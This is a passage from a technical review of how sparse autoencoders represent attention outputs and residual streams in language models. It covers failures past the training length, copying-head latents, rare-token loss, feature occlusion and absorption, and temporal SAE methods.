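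Only about 50 latents scored high. Each fires over a range of neighbouring positions and peaks somewhere within it. These position latents are largely separate from the token latents. A given token activates some latents strongly at every position, along with weaker position latents that change along the text.

Fifty latents can cover 128 positions because neighbouring position vectors point in very similar directions, and the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicate latents. A label such as "around position 40" can be accurate for one of these latents, but a list of such labels leaves out how the position vectors are arranged relative to each other.

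Beyond position 128, the reconstruction error grows so much that a random vector of similar length would do better. The encoder explains why. Before its nonlinear step, latent $i$ receives

$$a_i=w_i\cdot e_s+w_i\cdot p_s+\beta_i,$$

where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix and $\beta_i$ its bias. During training, the SAE adjusts $w_i$ and $\beta_i$ so that the position term does little harm at the 128 positions it sees. Nothing constrains $w_i\cdot p_s$ at position 600. With invented numbers, suppose that a latent for arrows receives −1 from the token "leep" and the bias together, and between −0.5 and 0.5 from any position in the training range. It stays silent on "leep" there. If position 600 contributes 2, the total is 1 and the latent fires.

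The real SAE has a latent for arrows such as "->" that fires on "leep" late in a text. The position latents also fire incorrectly, as if the token were much earlier in the text. The SAE therefore has no latents for the new position vectors, and those vectors activate unrelated latents. Further training on a small number of longer texts might fix both problems, but the researchers did not try this.

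### Texts longer than those in training

The failure also appears deeper in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. In tests of SAEs trained on 128-token texts, the number of active latents and the reconstruction error both rose steeply after position 128, and splicing in the reconstructions raised the model's loss. The SAEs on the first few layers did worst, while the one at the deepest site kept working until about position 200.

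Position vectors are probably only part of the explanation there. Activations at the model's input are about ten times smaller than those at later layers, so position vectors make up only a small part of what an SAE at a later layer has to reconstruct. For an SAE trained on short texts, long texts may also produce other activations unlike those in its training data.

Pythia-70M, a small model with rotary embeddings, did not show the failure. That fits the position-vector explanation, but its SAEs were also trained differently, on texts of varying length up to 128 tokens. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the training texts.

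Attention-output SAEs could have the same weakness. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs only on 128-token texts, and any position vector reaches the SAEs through $W_V$. If $W_V$ preserves position, a head at position 600 that attends to nearby tokens will write vectors unlike those in the SAE's training data, while one that attends to the beginning of the text will write vectors closer to that data. The damage could therefore differ from head to head. If $W_V$ filters position out, there may be no damage from this source.

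No one appears to have published a test of attention-output SAEs on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Such a test would take little work for GPT-2 Small, because the SAEs are public and the model accepts 1,024 tokens. The Gemma-2B SAE would be a useful comparison, since it was also trained on 128-token sequences but Gemma-2B uses rotary embeddings.

The nearest evidence comes from Lieberum and colleagues, who plotted reconstruction error against position for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. For attention, the error starts close to zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens and is roughly flat after about 100. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. For the residual stream, it rises for longer before leveling off. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text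 to use, whereas much of what MLP layers do is process short phrases that need little context.

The flat curve is reassuring for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the length tested, but it doesn't show what happens at position 50,000. Lieberum and colleagues also measured how the loss from splicing varies with position, but their results were too noisy to show more than a slightly smaller loss at the first few tokens, mainly for the residual stream.

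### Position in queries and keys

Position affects where a head attends more than what it moves. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, from a two-week research sprint, trained SAEs on the queries and keys of single heads. One was a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it, in attn-only-2l, a two-layer model with no MLPs.

The texts were 128 tokens long. An SAE with 128 latents did not learn a latent for every position, but one with 256 latents learned them for more than 120 positions. To check how specific these latents were, the researcher took the 2,000 tokens, out of 500,000, on which each latent fired most strongly. For most latents, all 2,000 tokens were at the same position. Some latents were shared between two neighbouring positions, and about ten did not depend on position.

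The latents also reproduce the head's behaviour. The query latent for each position has a large dot product with the key latent for the position before it, as with positions 40 and 39. Replacing the queries and keys with their reconstructions gave an attention pattern close to the original, and the pattern still worked with a copying head in the second layer. Loss recovered was 97% for queries and 92% for keys.

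The head also responds to content. One of the key latents that don't depend on position fires on word beginnings such as "gr" and "bl", and it matches a query latent that fires on word endings such as "ist" and "er". Together they strengthen attention between two pieces of the same word.

A dictionary of position pairs is a poor way to describe this head in long contexts. The head's rule is to attend one token back, but the dictionary represents it as more than a hundred separate pairs, such as 40 with 39 and 41 with 40, and has none for positions beyond the length of the training texts. In a context of 1,024 tokens, such a dictionary would need about a thousand query latents and as many key latents for this one head. Each latent would fire on only one token in a thousand, and a reader who looked at it alone would learn a position but not the rule.

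GPT-2 Small shows a less extreme version. In head 11 of layer 4, another previous-token head, each latent spreads over 10 to 20 positions, except for clear latents for positions 0 and 1 and occasionally one or two others. At that width, 50 to 100 latents could cover 1,024 positions. The researcher tried dictionaries of 128 to 16,384 latents, a wide range of sparsity penalties and up to 500 million training activations, but found no sharper latents and was unsure whether any exist. The reconstructed attention pattern was still reasonably good.

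Rotary models don't need such a list, because the rotation is known exactly. Suppose an SAE on the unrotated queries has a latent with direction $u_i$ and activation $f_i$, and one on the unrotated keys has a latent with direction $v_j$ and activation $g_j$. The pair contributes

$$f_i\,g_j\;u_i\cdot R_{s-t}\,v_j$$

to the score, before scaling. A researcher can calculate this for every distance without training a single position latent. The result describes how distance affects that pair of features, though still not why the head chose one token over the competing ones.

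### A positional signal that latents recovered

Attention-output SAEs have also identified a positional signal that earlier work had left unexplained. Researchers had already traced the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and other heads use their output to shift attention from "John" to "Mary". The positional signal is the part of that output that points to the first "John", but no one knew whether it encoded an absolute position, the distance between the two occurrences of "John", or something else.

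Kissane and colleagues rewrote the output of attention layer 5 at the second "John" as SAE latents plus the error term. They then set the latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Hundreds of latents fire there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the difference by more than 0.2 on average when zeroed. Removing the error term had little effect by comparison. All three latents fire on repeated tokens, and their activation depends on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

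This suggested that the signal was position relative to a marker. To test this without SAEs, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts, took the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and put them into the model's run on the original prompt. One set of altered prompts had different names, filler text at the start and more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name. These edits change the absolute positions and the distance between the occurrences but keep the name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the score difference, measured against deleting the outputs. When the only change was to replace "and" with "alongside", it kept 43%.

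Other replacements gave similar results (29% for "including", 33% for "besides", 35% for a comma and 47% for "with"), except "plus", at 68%. The signal is evidently graded. Words used much like "and" may partly activate the same latents, or the model may have a weaker cue that doesn't need the word. The percentages alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Later heads use this signal to compute their attention scores. Kissane and colleagues followed one path from layer 5, through a head in layer 8, to the query of a head in layer 9 that copies names. They broke the resulting attention score into pairs of latents, each with an attention-output latent on the query side and a residual-stream latent on the key side. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in this part of the score over 100 prompts, while all the terms involving an SAE error explained about 15%.

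The pairs also work differently in the two versions of the task. They lower attention to the name after "and" when that name is the repeated one, and raise it when the repeated name came before "and", which makes the name after "and" the right answer.

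## Features for single tokens and names

In the sentence about John and Mary, three latents were enough to carry the position of the repeated name. The names themselves need many more, because a latent for "came before 'and'" applies to any pair of people, while a latent for "Mary" doesn't help when the answer is "Sally". A dictionary that covers everything an attention layer can copy therefore needs a huge number of latents, most of which would rarely fire.

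### One latent for each copied token

A copying head must write a different vector for each token it can copy so that later layers can distinguish "Sally" from "Mary". GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but each head writes only 64 numbers into $z$, so the vectors for different tokens must overlap. An SAE can still give each token its own latent because a head usually copies only one or two tokens at a time.

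The "board" latent in GELU-2L shows how specific such a latent can be. On random repeated text, it fires only where "board" is about to repeat. It does not fire when the model expects "board" for another reason, as in a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", unless "chalkboard" has appeared earlier in the text. Kissane and colleagues searched a million tokens for places where the pattern held but the latent did not fire. They found 68, and on inspection "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token. When they deleted the latent, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from tokens where "board" was the correct prediction.

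They then looked for other latents of this kind in the same SAE. Head 1.6 does most of this copying in the layer, so they took all 586 latents with a score of at least 0.6 for that head. For each one, they found the token whose probability it raises most and sampled 200 texts containing that token. A latent passed if more than 60% of the texts fitted the copying pattern, in which the latent does not fire the first time a given word leads to the token but fires when the same word appears again. Of the 586 latents, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control latents with scores below 0.1 for head 1.6.

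The controls make it unlikely that the family is an accident of the test, but its size is less certain. Kissane and colleagues estimate that it makes up about 5% of the SAE's live latents. They call the method crude and expect many false positives and false negatives, and the cutoff excludes latents that other heads help to write.

The SAE has 16,384 latents and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the SAE could not have a copying latent for every token even if every latent were a copying latent. The 450 latents cover at most 0.9% of the vocabulary, since some may predict the same token. Kissane and colleagues conclude that if there are many families with one latent per token, larger models may need extremely wide SAEs.

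The family also describes a simple behavior at unnecessary length. Head 1.6 follows roughly one rule in all these cases, which is to copy whatever followed the current word last time. The SAE lists the results of this rule, much as the SAE on a previous-token head listed pairs of positions. The size of the dictionary limits the list, and the list doesn't show that the head can also copy tokens missing from it.

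### Why rare tokens lose

Which tokens get a latent depends on how much each latent lowers the training loss. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation on a share $p$ of tokens, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, the squared error on each of those tokens is $a^2$. With a latent and an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best activation is $f=a-\lambda/2$, as long as $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The error and the penalty then add up to $\lambda a-\lambda^2/4$, so the average saving per token is

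$$p\left(a^2-\lambda a+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right)=p\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2\approx p\,a^2\quad\text{for a small penalty.}$$

A penalty on the number of active latents gives $p(a^2-\lambda)$ instead. Either way, the saving is about the firing rate times the squared activation.

In an example with invented numbers, a latent for a rare surname fires on one token in a million with an activation of 3, and a latent for a faint regularity fires on one token in a thousand with an activation of 0.2. The surname latent reduces the average squared error per token by 0.000009, and the other reduces it by 0.00004, more than four times as much. Yet on each token where the surname occurs, leaving out its latent adds 225 times as much squared error as leaving out the other latent adds on each of its own tokens. A dictionary with room for only one of them will usually end up with the faint regularity.

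Several latents can represent the same common token. In GPT-2 Small, the six latents that draw most heavily on head 0.1 are all variants of "of".

Two steps in the usual procedure can remove or exclude latents for rare tokens. Kissane and colleagues reset latents that fired extremely rarely during training, a standard remedy for dead latents, but this can also reset a latent that was slowly learning a rare name. When they rated latents for interpretability, they left out those that did not fire at least once in 100,000 inputs, so even a perfect latent for a rare enough name would count as dead.

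### How 0.9% can look like 59%

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the token of rank $r$ occurs in proportion to $1/r$. Suppose this holds exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that heads copy each token in proportion to its frequency, and that the 450 latents go to the 450 commonest tokens. Their share of all copied tokens is

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{450}1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{50{,}000}1/r}\approx\frac{6.69}{11.40}\approx 59\%.$$

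Latents for 0.9% of the tokens cover 59% of the occurrences. If every copied token mattered equally to the model, and tokens without a latent got no help from the others, the SAE would recover 59% of the loss from copying. Reaching 90% would take about 16,000 latents for this one family, nearly the entire dictionary. By the same calculation, every token beyond about rank 8,800, more than 80% of the vocabulary, would occur less than once in 100,000 tokens, which makes the cutoff for dead latents harsh.

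The assumptions may overstate the problem in one way and understate it in another. Names tend to cluster, so a surname that is rare on the web may appear thirty times in one article, and a copying latent for it would fire more often than its overall frequency suggests. However, copying helps most with tokens that are hard to guess. A model would give "the" a fair probability without looking back, but it is unlikely to produce an unusual surname unless attention copies it. Squared error doesn't account for this difference, so the tokens without latents are likely to be the ones for which copying matters most.

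Latents may not go to the most common tokens first. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) sorted latents that respond to a single token, at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, by how common that token is. Of these latents, 66.5% responded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, 5.7% to the 1,000 most common tokens, and 27.8% to tokens ranked beyond 10,000. The paper calls the middle band a "Goldilocks zone", where tokens are common enough to get a latent but not so common that the model relies on context instead.

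The bands differ greatly in size, though. The 1,000 most common tokens make up only 2% of the vocabulary, and the tokens beyond rank 10,000 make up 80%. On average, a middle-ranking token has about 1.3 times as many latents as a very common one and more than ten times as many as a rare one, so the shortage is nearly all among rare tokens. These figures are for single-token latents in general, and copying latents may be distributed differently. The distribution matters a great deal in the Zipf example, where the 450 latents would cover about 3% of occurrences instead of 59% if they belonged to the tokens ranked 1,001 to 1,450.

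### Error by token frequency

The rarity argument predicts that SAEs reconstruct rare tokens worse than common ones. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) found this in a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. When the model's input was the start token followed by a single token, the reconstruction error at layers 5, 8 and 11 was lower for more common tokens. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens. The paper estimates that 35% to 45% of the latents mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and attributes this to the training data, in which some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others.

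Their remedy is to stop using latents for this job. They add a table to the SAE with one learned vector $T$ for each token in the vocabulary, so that the reconstruction at a position with token $t$ becomes

$$\hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+b+T(t).$$

The SAE looks the vector up, so it doesn't have to detect the token, and no latent can displace the entry for a rare token. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs reconstructed as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. At three layers of Pythia-1.4B, splicing in an ordinary TopK SAE raised the loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5%, while splicing in one with the table raised it by 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. The Pythia comparisons are preliminary because Dooms and Wilhelm trained those SAEs on only 70 million tokens.

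The table works because the residual stream at a position carries a great deal of information about the token there. An attention output mostly carries information about other tokens. At the second "Aunt", the table would return the entry for "Aunt", while the missing information is "Sally". A version for attention would have to look up the tokens that the head attended to and weight each entry by the attention pattern,

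$$\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\,T_h(\text{token}_s),$$

with a separate table $T_h$ for each head. That is close to writing down the copying rule itself, with one entry per token and no need for the token to be common. It would leave the latents free for whatever else the head does. It would also put the attention pattern into the reconstruction, so it would explain what the head copied and leave open why it looked there.

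### The name task, layer by layer

The John-and-Mary task is a more direct test with names. Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured the average score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". They also measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The table lists the results with each SAE's width and the loss it recovers on ordinary text.

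| Layer | Heads in the name circuit | Latents | Loss recovered on ordinary text | Score difference after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detect repeated tokens | 24,576 | 99% | Clearly lower |
| 1–6 | Detect repeated tokens and what came before them | 24,576 (layer 5: 49,152) | 78–90% | About the same |
| 7 | Steer attention away from the repeated name | 49,152 | 83% | Clearly lower |
| 8 | Steer attention away from the repeated name | 24,576 | 76% | Clearly lower |
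| 9–11 | Copy the answer, or hold it back | 24,576 | 83–89% | Higher, but predictions diverge |

Loss recovered predicts this outcome poorly. The layer 0 SAE has the best percentage but fails, while the layer 1 SAE has one of the worst and passes.

The rise in score difference at layers 9 to 11 does not show that the reconstructions are better. The KL divergence there is relatively high, so the SAEs are changing the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these SAEs lack latents for copy suppression, in which heads lower the probability of a token the model is already about to repeat. In the original model, such heads slightly lower the score of "Mary", so a reconstruction that leaves out their contribution would score it too high.

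The pattern was the same when the researchers spliced in SAEs for several layers at once, grouped by the layers' role in the circuit. The SAEs for the middle layers that detect repetition were good enough to work with, but those for layer 0 and the later layers were not, so the researchers could not trace the whole circuit in latents.

They explain the difference by suggesting that the middle layers mostly need general features, such as "this token is a duplicate", while the late layers need specific ones, such as "the name Mary comes next". There would be far more specific features, each of them rarer, so an SAE would be less likely to learn them. This fits the rarity argument and has some support. Among 30 random latents from the later layers, Kissane and colleagues found a relatively large number that predict one particular name. The heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on both which name was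 repeated and where it stood.

The hypothesis remains untested. It was a guess about the late layers and does not explain layer 0. The layer 7 SAE failed with twice the usual number of latents, while the equally wide layer 5 SAE passed. This is evidence against the idea that a modest increase in width would be enough, but it does not refute the hypothesis, since 49,152 latents are still fewer than the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. "John" and "Mary" are also common names, so if rarity is the cause, it must be the combination of a name with a role that is rare, such as "John is the repeated name". Sorting the test prompts by how common their names are would show whether splicing does more damage with rarer names.

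For the same task, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary for GPT-2 Small by hand. For each head in the circuit, they averaged the activations over all prompts with a given correct name, a given repeated name or a given order of names, and subtracted the overall mean. Adding three of these vectors to the overall mean approximated an activation well. Replacing one vector with another, such as the "Mary" vector with the "Sally" vector, gave the same prediction as actually changing the prompt more than 80% of the time.

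So these heads have a simple sparse description with a vector for each name, but SAEs only partly recovered it. The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained only on prompts from the name task gave clearly worse approximations than the handmade dictionary. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse still, and editing a name through them often meant changing 32 or more latents. The rarity argument predicts this order, because names in these roles appear constantly in the task data and rarely on the web. But the SAEs trained on the task also had nothing else to represent, so the comparison can't isolate rarity as the cause.

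### A slightly stronger feature hides a weaker one

SAEs can fail to learn latents for names even when the names are not rare. Head 10.0 is one of the heads that copy the answer. At the last word of the prompt, its query contains both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the score difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on this query, using only prompts from the task, and looked for latents that match a single name. They scored each match by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the name's occurrences that it catches. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs reliably learned latents for correct names but very few for repeated names.

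They call this feature occlusion. The two sets of names occur equally often and both matter to the model, but the vectors for correct names are slightly longer. To check whether length was the cause, they used their handmade dictionary to subtract part of the correct-name vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more latents for repeated names appeared.

A small difference in a feature's length can make a large difference to its saving. With a penalty of weight 1, a feature of length 1 saves $(1-0.5)^2=0.25$ each time it occurs, while one that is 20% longer saves $(1.2-0.5)^2=0.49$, or 96% more.

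A shortage of latents can't fully explain the occlusion, though. The main SAEs in the study had 1,024 latents, 16 for each of the query's 64 dimensions. The training prompts used 108 names, so one latent for each name in each of the two roles would take only 216, but the SAEs used their latents for something else. Making an SAE wider may therefore not be enough to recover an occluded feature.

The evidence comes from the query of a single head, and an attention output might behave differently. But the conditions for occlusion are common enough, because a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. A latent for what one head copied therefore shares the activation with anything other heads wrote more strongly.

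### Ten latents for a choice of two

The query of head 10.0 also reflects whether the repeated name came first or second. This feature has only two values and needs very few latents, but Makelov and colleagues found that the SAEs regularly divided it among ten or more, which used up some of the spare latents. Each of these latents fired on a small group of prompts with the same order of names. The groups mostly did not overlap, and the researchers could find no meaning in them. They call this over-splitting.

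Overfitting, in which the latents pick up accidents of the training prompts, seems an unlikely explanation, because SAEs trained from other random starting points or on other prompts produced latents more similar than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues then built a toy case with activations scattered around two centres. The natural dictionary has one latent for each centre, but a suitably random dictionary with enough latents achieved a lower training loss, whatever the weight of the L1 penalty and the amount of data. The extra latents lower the loss by helping to reconstruct the scatter around each centre, even though they don't represent anything, and the objective has no term to discourage them.

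*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that dictionary learning inevitably splits concepts that form a hierarchy, so finding a feature split into pieces is not evidence that the model itself lacks the whole feature.

Names form such a hierarchy, because every "Sally" is also a first name. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the basic case of a general feature and a specific feature that occurs only with it, represented by perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. Let $w_1$ stand for "first name" and $w_2$ for "Sally". A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs a "Sally" token by activating both latents at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along $w_1+w_2$ reconstructs the token equally well with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which lowers both the penalty and the number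 of active latents.

Training therefore favours the merged latent, which is how absorption arises. Absorption makes a dictionary misleading in a way no splicing test will catch. For example, a researcher who counts how often a layer copies first names by using the latent with that label would miss the names common enough to have their own latents.

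## Information gathered over long contexts

The heads that copy "Sally" or "board" read mostly from one or two tokens. Other heads spread their attention over dozens or hundreds of tokens, so their output is an average of many value vectors. Such an average can contain a little information from many parts of the text, which is hard to describe with about 20 active latents.

### What an even average contains

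Suppose the vector at each source position is a sum of feature directions, $x_s=\sum_i c_{s,i}\,u_i$, where $c_{s,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $s$ and is zero for most features. One head then writes

$$\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_OW_V\,x_s=\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,c_{s,i}\Bigr)W_OW_V\,u_i.$$

Each feature's strength in the output is the attention-weighted average of its strengths at the source tokens. Any feature that is present on an attended token therefore enters the output, unless $W_OW_V$ filters it out.

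Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each present at strength 1 on 0.1% of tokens, independently of the others. A token has 10 features on average. An equally weighted average over $n$ tokens contains every feature that occurs on at least one of them, so its expected number of features is $10{,}000\,(1-0.999^n)$.

| Tokens averaged | Features in the output | Weight of a feature that occurred once | Variance covered by the 20 strongest features |
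|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | practically all |
| 128 | about 1,200 | 0.008 | about 7% |
| 1,024 | about 6,400 | 0.001 | about 4% |

The last column assumes that all feature directions are at right angles to each other. In the average over 128 tokens, more than 1,100 of the features occurred exactly once and have the same weight of 1/128, so no small group of them stands out. Training also does little to make an SAE represent them, because under an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, activating a latent for one of them lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is below 1/64.

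Dilution need not cause a large reconstruction error. A head in GPT-2 Small writes only 64 numbers into $z$, and 65 suitable directions can rebuild any such vector exactly with at most 64 of them active, but those directions would have no meaning of their own. The SAE's reconstruction can therefore become less accurate or its features harder to interpret, and only the loss of accuracy appears in the error term.

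### Why a topic survives averaging

The example assumes that the head attends evenly and that features occur independently, and neither is true of real text. With uneven attention, the squared length of the output's varying part is proportional to $\sum_s A_{t,s}^2$, so the inverse of this sum works as an effective number of tokens. In the invented pattern for the second "Aunt", with a weight of 0.81 on "Sally" and 0.015 on each of thirteen other tokens, this number is about 1.5, so the head dilutes very little even though it attends to all fourteen positions.

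Documents also repeat their subjects, so averaging over more tokens makes a sustained topic easier to detect. Suppose a feature for pets occurs on 10% of the tokens in a text about dogs, and the other features stay as rare as before. If attention averages the tokens evenly, the pet feature's weight is about 0.1 whatever the length of the text, while the one-off features shrink and partly cancel. The pet feature then accounts for about 11% of the output's squared deviation from its usual value after 128 tokens, and about half after 1,024.

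SAEs do find latents for information gathered over long contexts. Kissane and colleagues call them high-level context features and give the example of a latent that indicates the current text is about pets. They found this family in every model they studied. A single topic latent is a good sparse description of an average over many related words.

The same averaging hides brief topics. If the pet latent fires only above a threshold of 0.05 and the head attends evenly, a text of 128 tokens needs 7 pet words to activate it, and a text of 1,024 tokens needs 52. Ten sentences about a dog in the middle of a long contract could fail to activate the latent, even though the head attended to them. When the latent fires, it indicates the topic but not whether the words were "leash", "vet" or "kitten". The attention output holds a trace of each word, and an SAE with no latents for those traces leaves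 them in the error term.

### The assumption that tokens are independent

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the trouble starts with the training objective, which scores each token separately. In Bayesian terms, the squared error corresponds to the likelihood of the data and the sparsity penalty to a prior belief about the latents. Because the penalties add up over tokens, the prior is a product,

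$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(f_t)},$$

where $f_t$ is the vector of latent activations at token $t$ and $R$ is the penalty. This prior treats the latents at each token as independent draws from one fixed distribution. It follows that the number of active latents also has the same distribution at every position, whether the token is the tenth or the thousandth.

Researchers commonly train SAEs on shuffled activations. Kissane and colleagues, for example, mixed activations from many texts in a shuffled buffer so that no training step would use highly correlated ones. Their SAEs therefore could not learn anything from the order of the tokens.

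The prior is weaker than it may sound. It describes what the objective favours before training, and a trained SAE can still activate more latents late in a text if they reduce the error enough. Only a TopK SAE has a fixed number per token. However, the penalty for a latent is the same at every position, so if later activations contain more features of similar strength, either the total penalty or the error must increase.

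Lubana and colleagues also consider activations that lie on a smooth surface. They prove that if the surface has at least as many dimensions around some point as the SAE has active latents, an SAE with low error must use different sets of latents for some points that lie close together. Someone who follows individual latents through a text could therefore see a gradual change of topic as a series of abrupt switches.

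### Do activations become denser as the text gets longer?

To test the assumption, Lubana and colleagues measured activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't measure attention outputs. For each position in the text, they took activations from many texts, scaled them to length 1 and estimated the number of dimensions in use as

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}(C_t^2)},\qquad C_t=\mathbb E\,[x_tx_t^\top].$$

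This measure is about $k$ if the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of them point the same way. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

They take this as evidence that later tokens need more concepts. But $d(t)$ measures how varied the activations are across texts, and a varied collection can consist of very sparse vectors. If every text had one active feature at position 500, drawn evenly from 1,000 perpendicular ones, $d(500)$ would be 1,000 and one latent per token would be enough. Texts have little context to set them apart at early positions, so $d(t)$ should grow somewhat even if the number of features per token stays the same. The dilution argument concerns the number of features in one vector, which $d(t)$ does not determine.

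Lubana and colleagues also projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of this would happen by chance, so the researchers plot a baseline. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, so 500 unrelated directions would explain about 22% of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction, and more if the activations use only some of the space. The remaining dependence is still large, and a standard SAE can't use it because its encoder processes one token at a time.

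### A predictable part and a novel part

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts that share one dictionary $D$:

$$x_t\approx D\,z_{p,t}+D\,z_{n,t}.$$

A single-layer attention module computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, using the current token as its query. The method subtracts the predictable part and encodes the remainder with an ordinary sparse step to get the novel code $z_{n,t}$. Only the novel code has to be sparse. In principle, this avoids the dilution problem, since information accumulated over hundreds of tokens no longer has to share 20 latents with the current word.

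The new method did not reconstruct much better than ordinary SAEs. On web text in Gemma 2 2B, it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch so the number can vary by token. A TopK SAE explained 78% and a ReLU SAE 69%. The predictable part of the new method's reconstruction made up about 80% of its length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, while the novel part explained 66%. This suggests that much of the predictable part hardly changes from token to token.

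Lubana and colleagues split activations from short stories of up to 100 tokens into slow-changing and fast-changing components with about equal energy. They then measured how similar each code was to each component, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow component and 0.54 for the fast one. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow component and 0.18 for the fast one, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs therefore capture the slow component less well, even when they explain as much variance overall.

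One experiment used information that existed only in the context. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid, took a random walk of 500 steps over it and gave Gemma 2 2B the resulting list of words. With enough context, the model starts to predict neighbouring words on the grid, and its activations reflect the grid's layout. The predictable code reproduced the layout clearly, while the ordinary SAEs recovered only part of it. When the researchers used the predictable code to move the model to another place on the grid, its predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words, compared with essentially none when they made the same edit with ordinary SAE codes.

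Four out of nine is a modest success. In Llama-3.1-8B, the novel part often dominated during training and made the predictable part useless, until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a late layer of the same model, the predictable part did not dominate. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context they no longer need for predicting the next word, which would make ordinary SAEs a better fit there.

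### How much of the error earlier tokens explain

If SAEs miss information that persists over many tokens, their feature activations on earlier tokens should help predict their reconstruction error on the current one. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested this in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, using the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

They first checked whether a latent's direction stays present after the latent fires, by measuring how much further the activation extends along that direction a given number of tokens later than it does for the average token. This excess shrank roughly as the distance to the power −0.32 in natural documents, and to the power of about −0.9 in a control made of sentences from different documents. At a distance of 512 tokens, the fitted curves leave about 14% of the excess at distance 1 for natural documents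 and less than 0.5% for the control. The persistence thus depends mostly on the document having a continuous subject.

They then added a correction to the reconstruction,

$$\hat x_t'=\hat x_t+\sum_j w_{\tau,j}\,f_j(x_{t-\tau})\,d_j,$$

with one fitted weight $w_{\tau,j}$ for each latent at each distance $\tau$. For a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the correction removed 0.89% of the squared error on held-out documents at a distance of one token and 0.22% at 32 tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, it removed about 0.40% at one token and only 0.02% at 16. Activations from unrelated documents did not help at all, so the small gains do come from the context.

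These numbers are far smaller than the 15% to 72% of the error that Engels and colleagues predicted with a matrix applied to the current activation. But the correction is deliberately limited to one earlier token at a time, and each latent can add only to its own direction. It also can't recover information for which the dictionary has no latent, which is the kind that dilution would hide. The result rules out a large, simple gain from tracking which latents fired recently, but a correction that uses earlier tokens in more complex ways could still recover more.

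At attention outputs the past could matter more. If a head attends evenly to every token so far, and $v_t$ is the contribution of token $t$, its output satisfies

$$o_t=\frac{t-1}{t}\,o_{t-1}+\frac1t\,v_t.$$

At position 128, more than 99% of the weight is on tokens that were already in the average at position 127. An SAE's error on such an output should therefore change slowly from token to token and be easy to predict. A head that attends to a different target at each token would not show this pattern.

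### Dictionaries with a memory

The Persistent SAE that Luo and colleagues propose has almost the same recursion. Each latent $j$ keeps a state $h_j$ and updates it with the sparse activation $a_j$ of the current token,

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)},$$

and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Training sets $\lambda_j$ for each latent, up to a limit of 0.999. In the even average above, the corresponding value is about 0.992 at position 128 and 0.999 at position 1,024. For a head that really averaged evenly, a Persistent SAE could describe each token by the ten or so features it adds, instead of the 1,200 that have accumulated.

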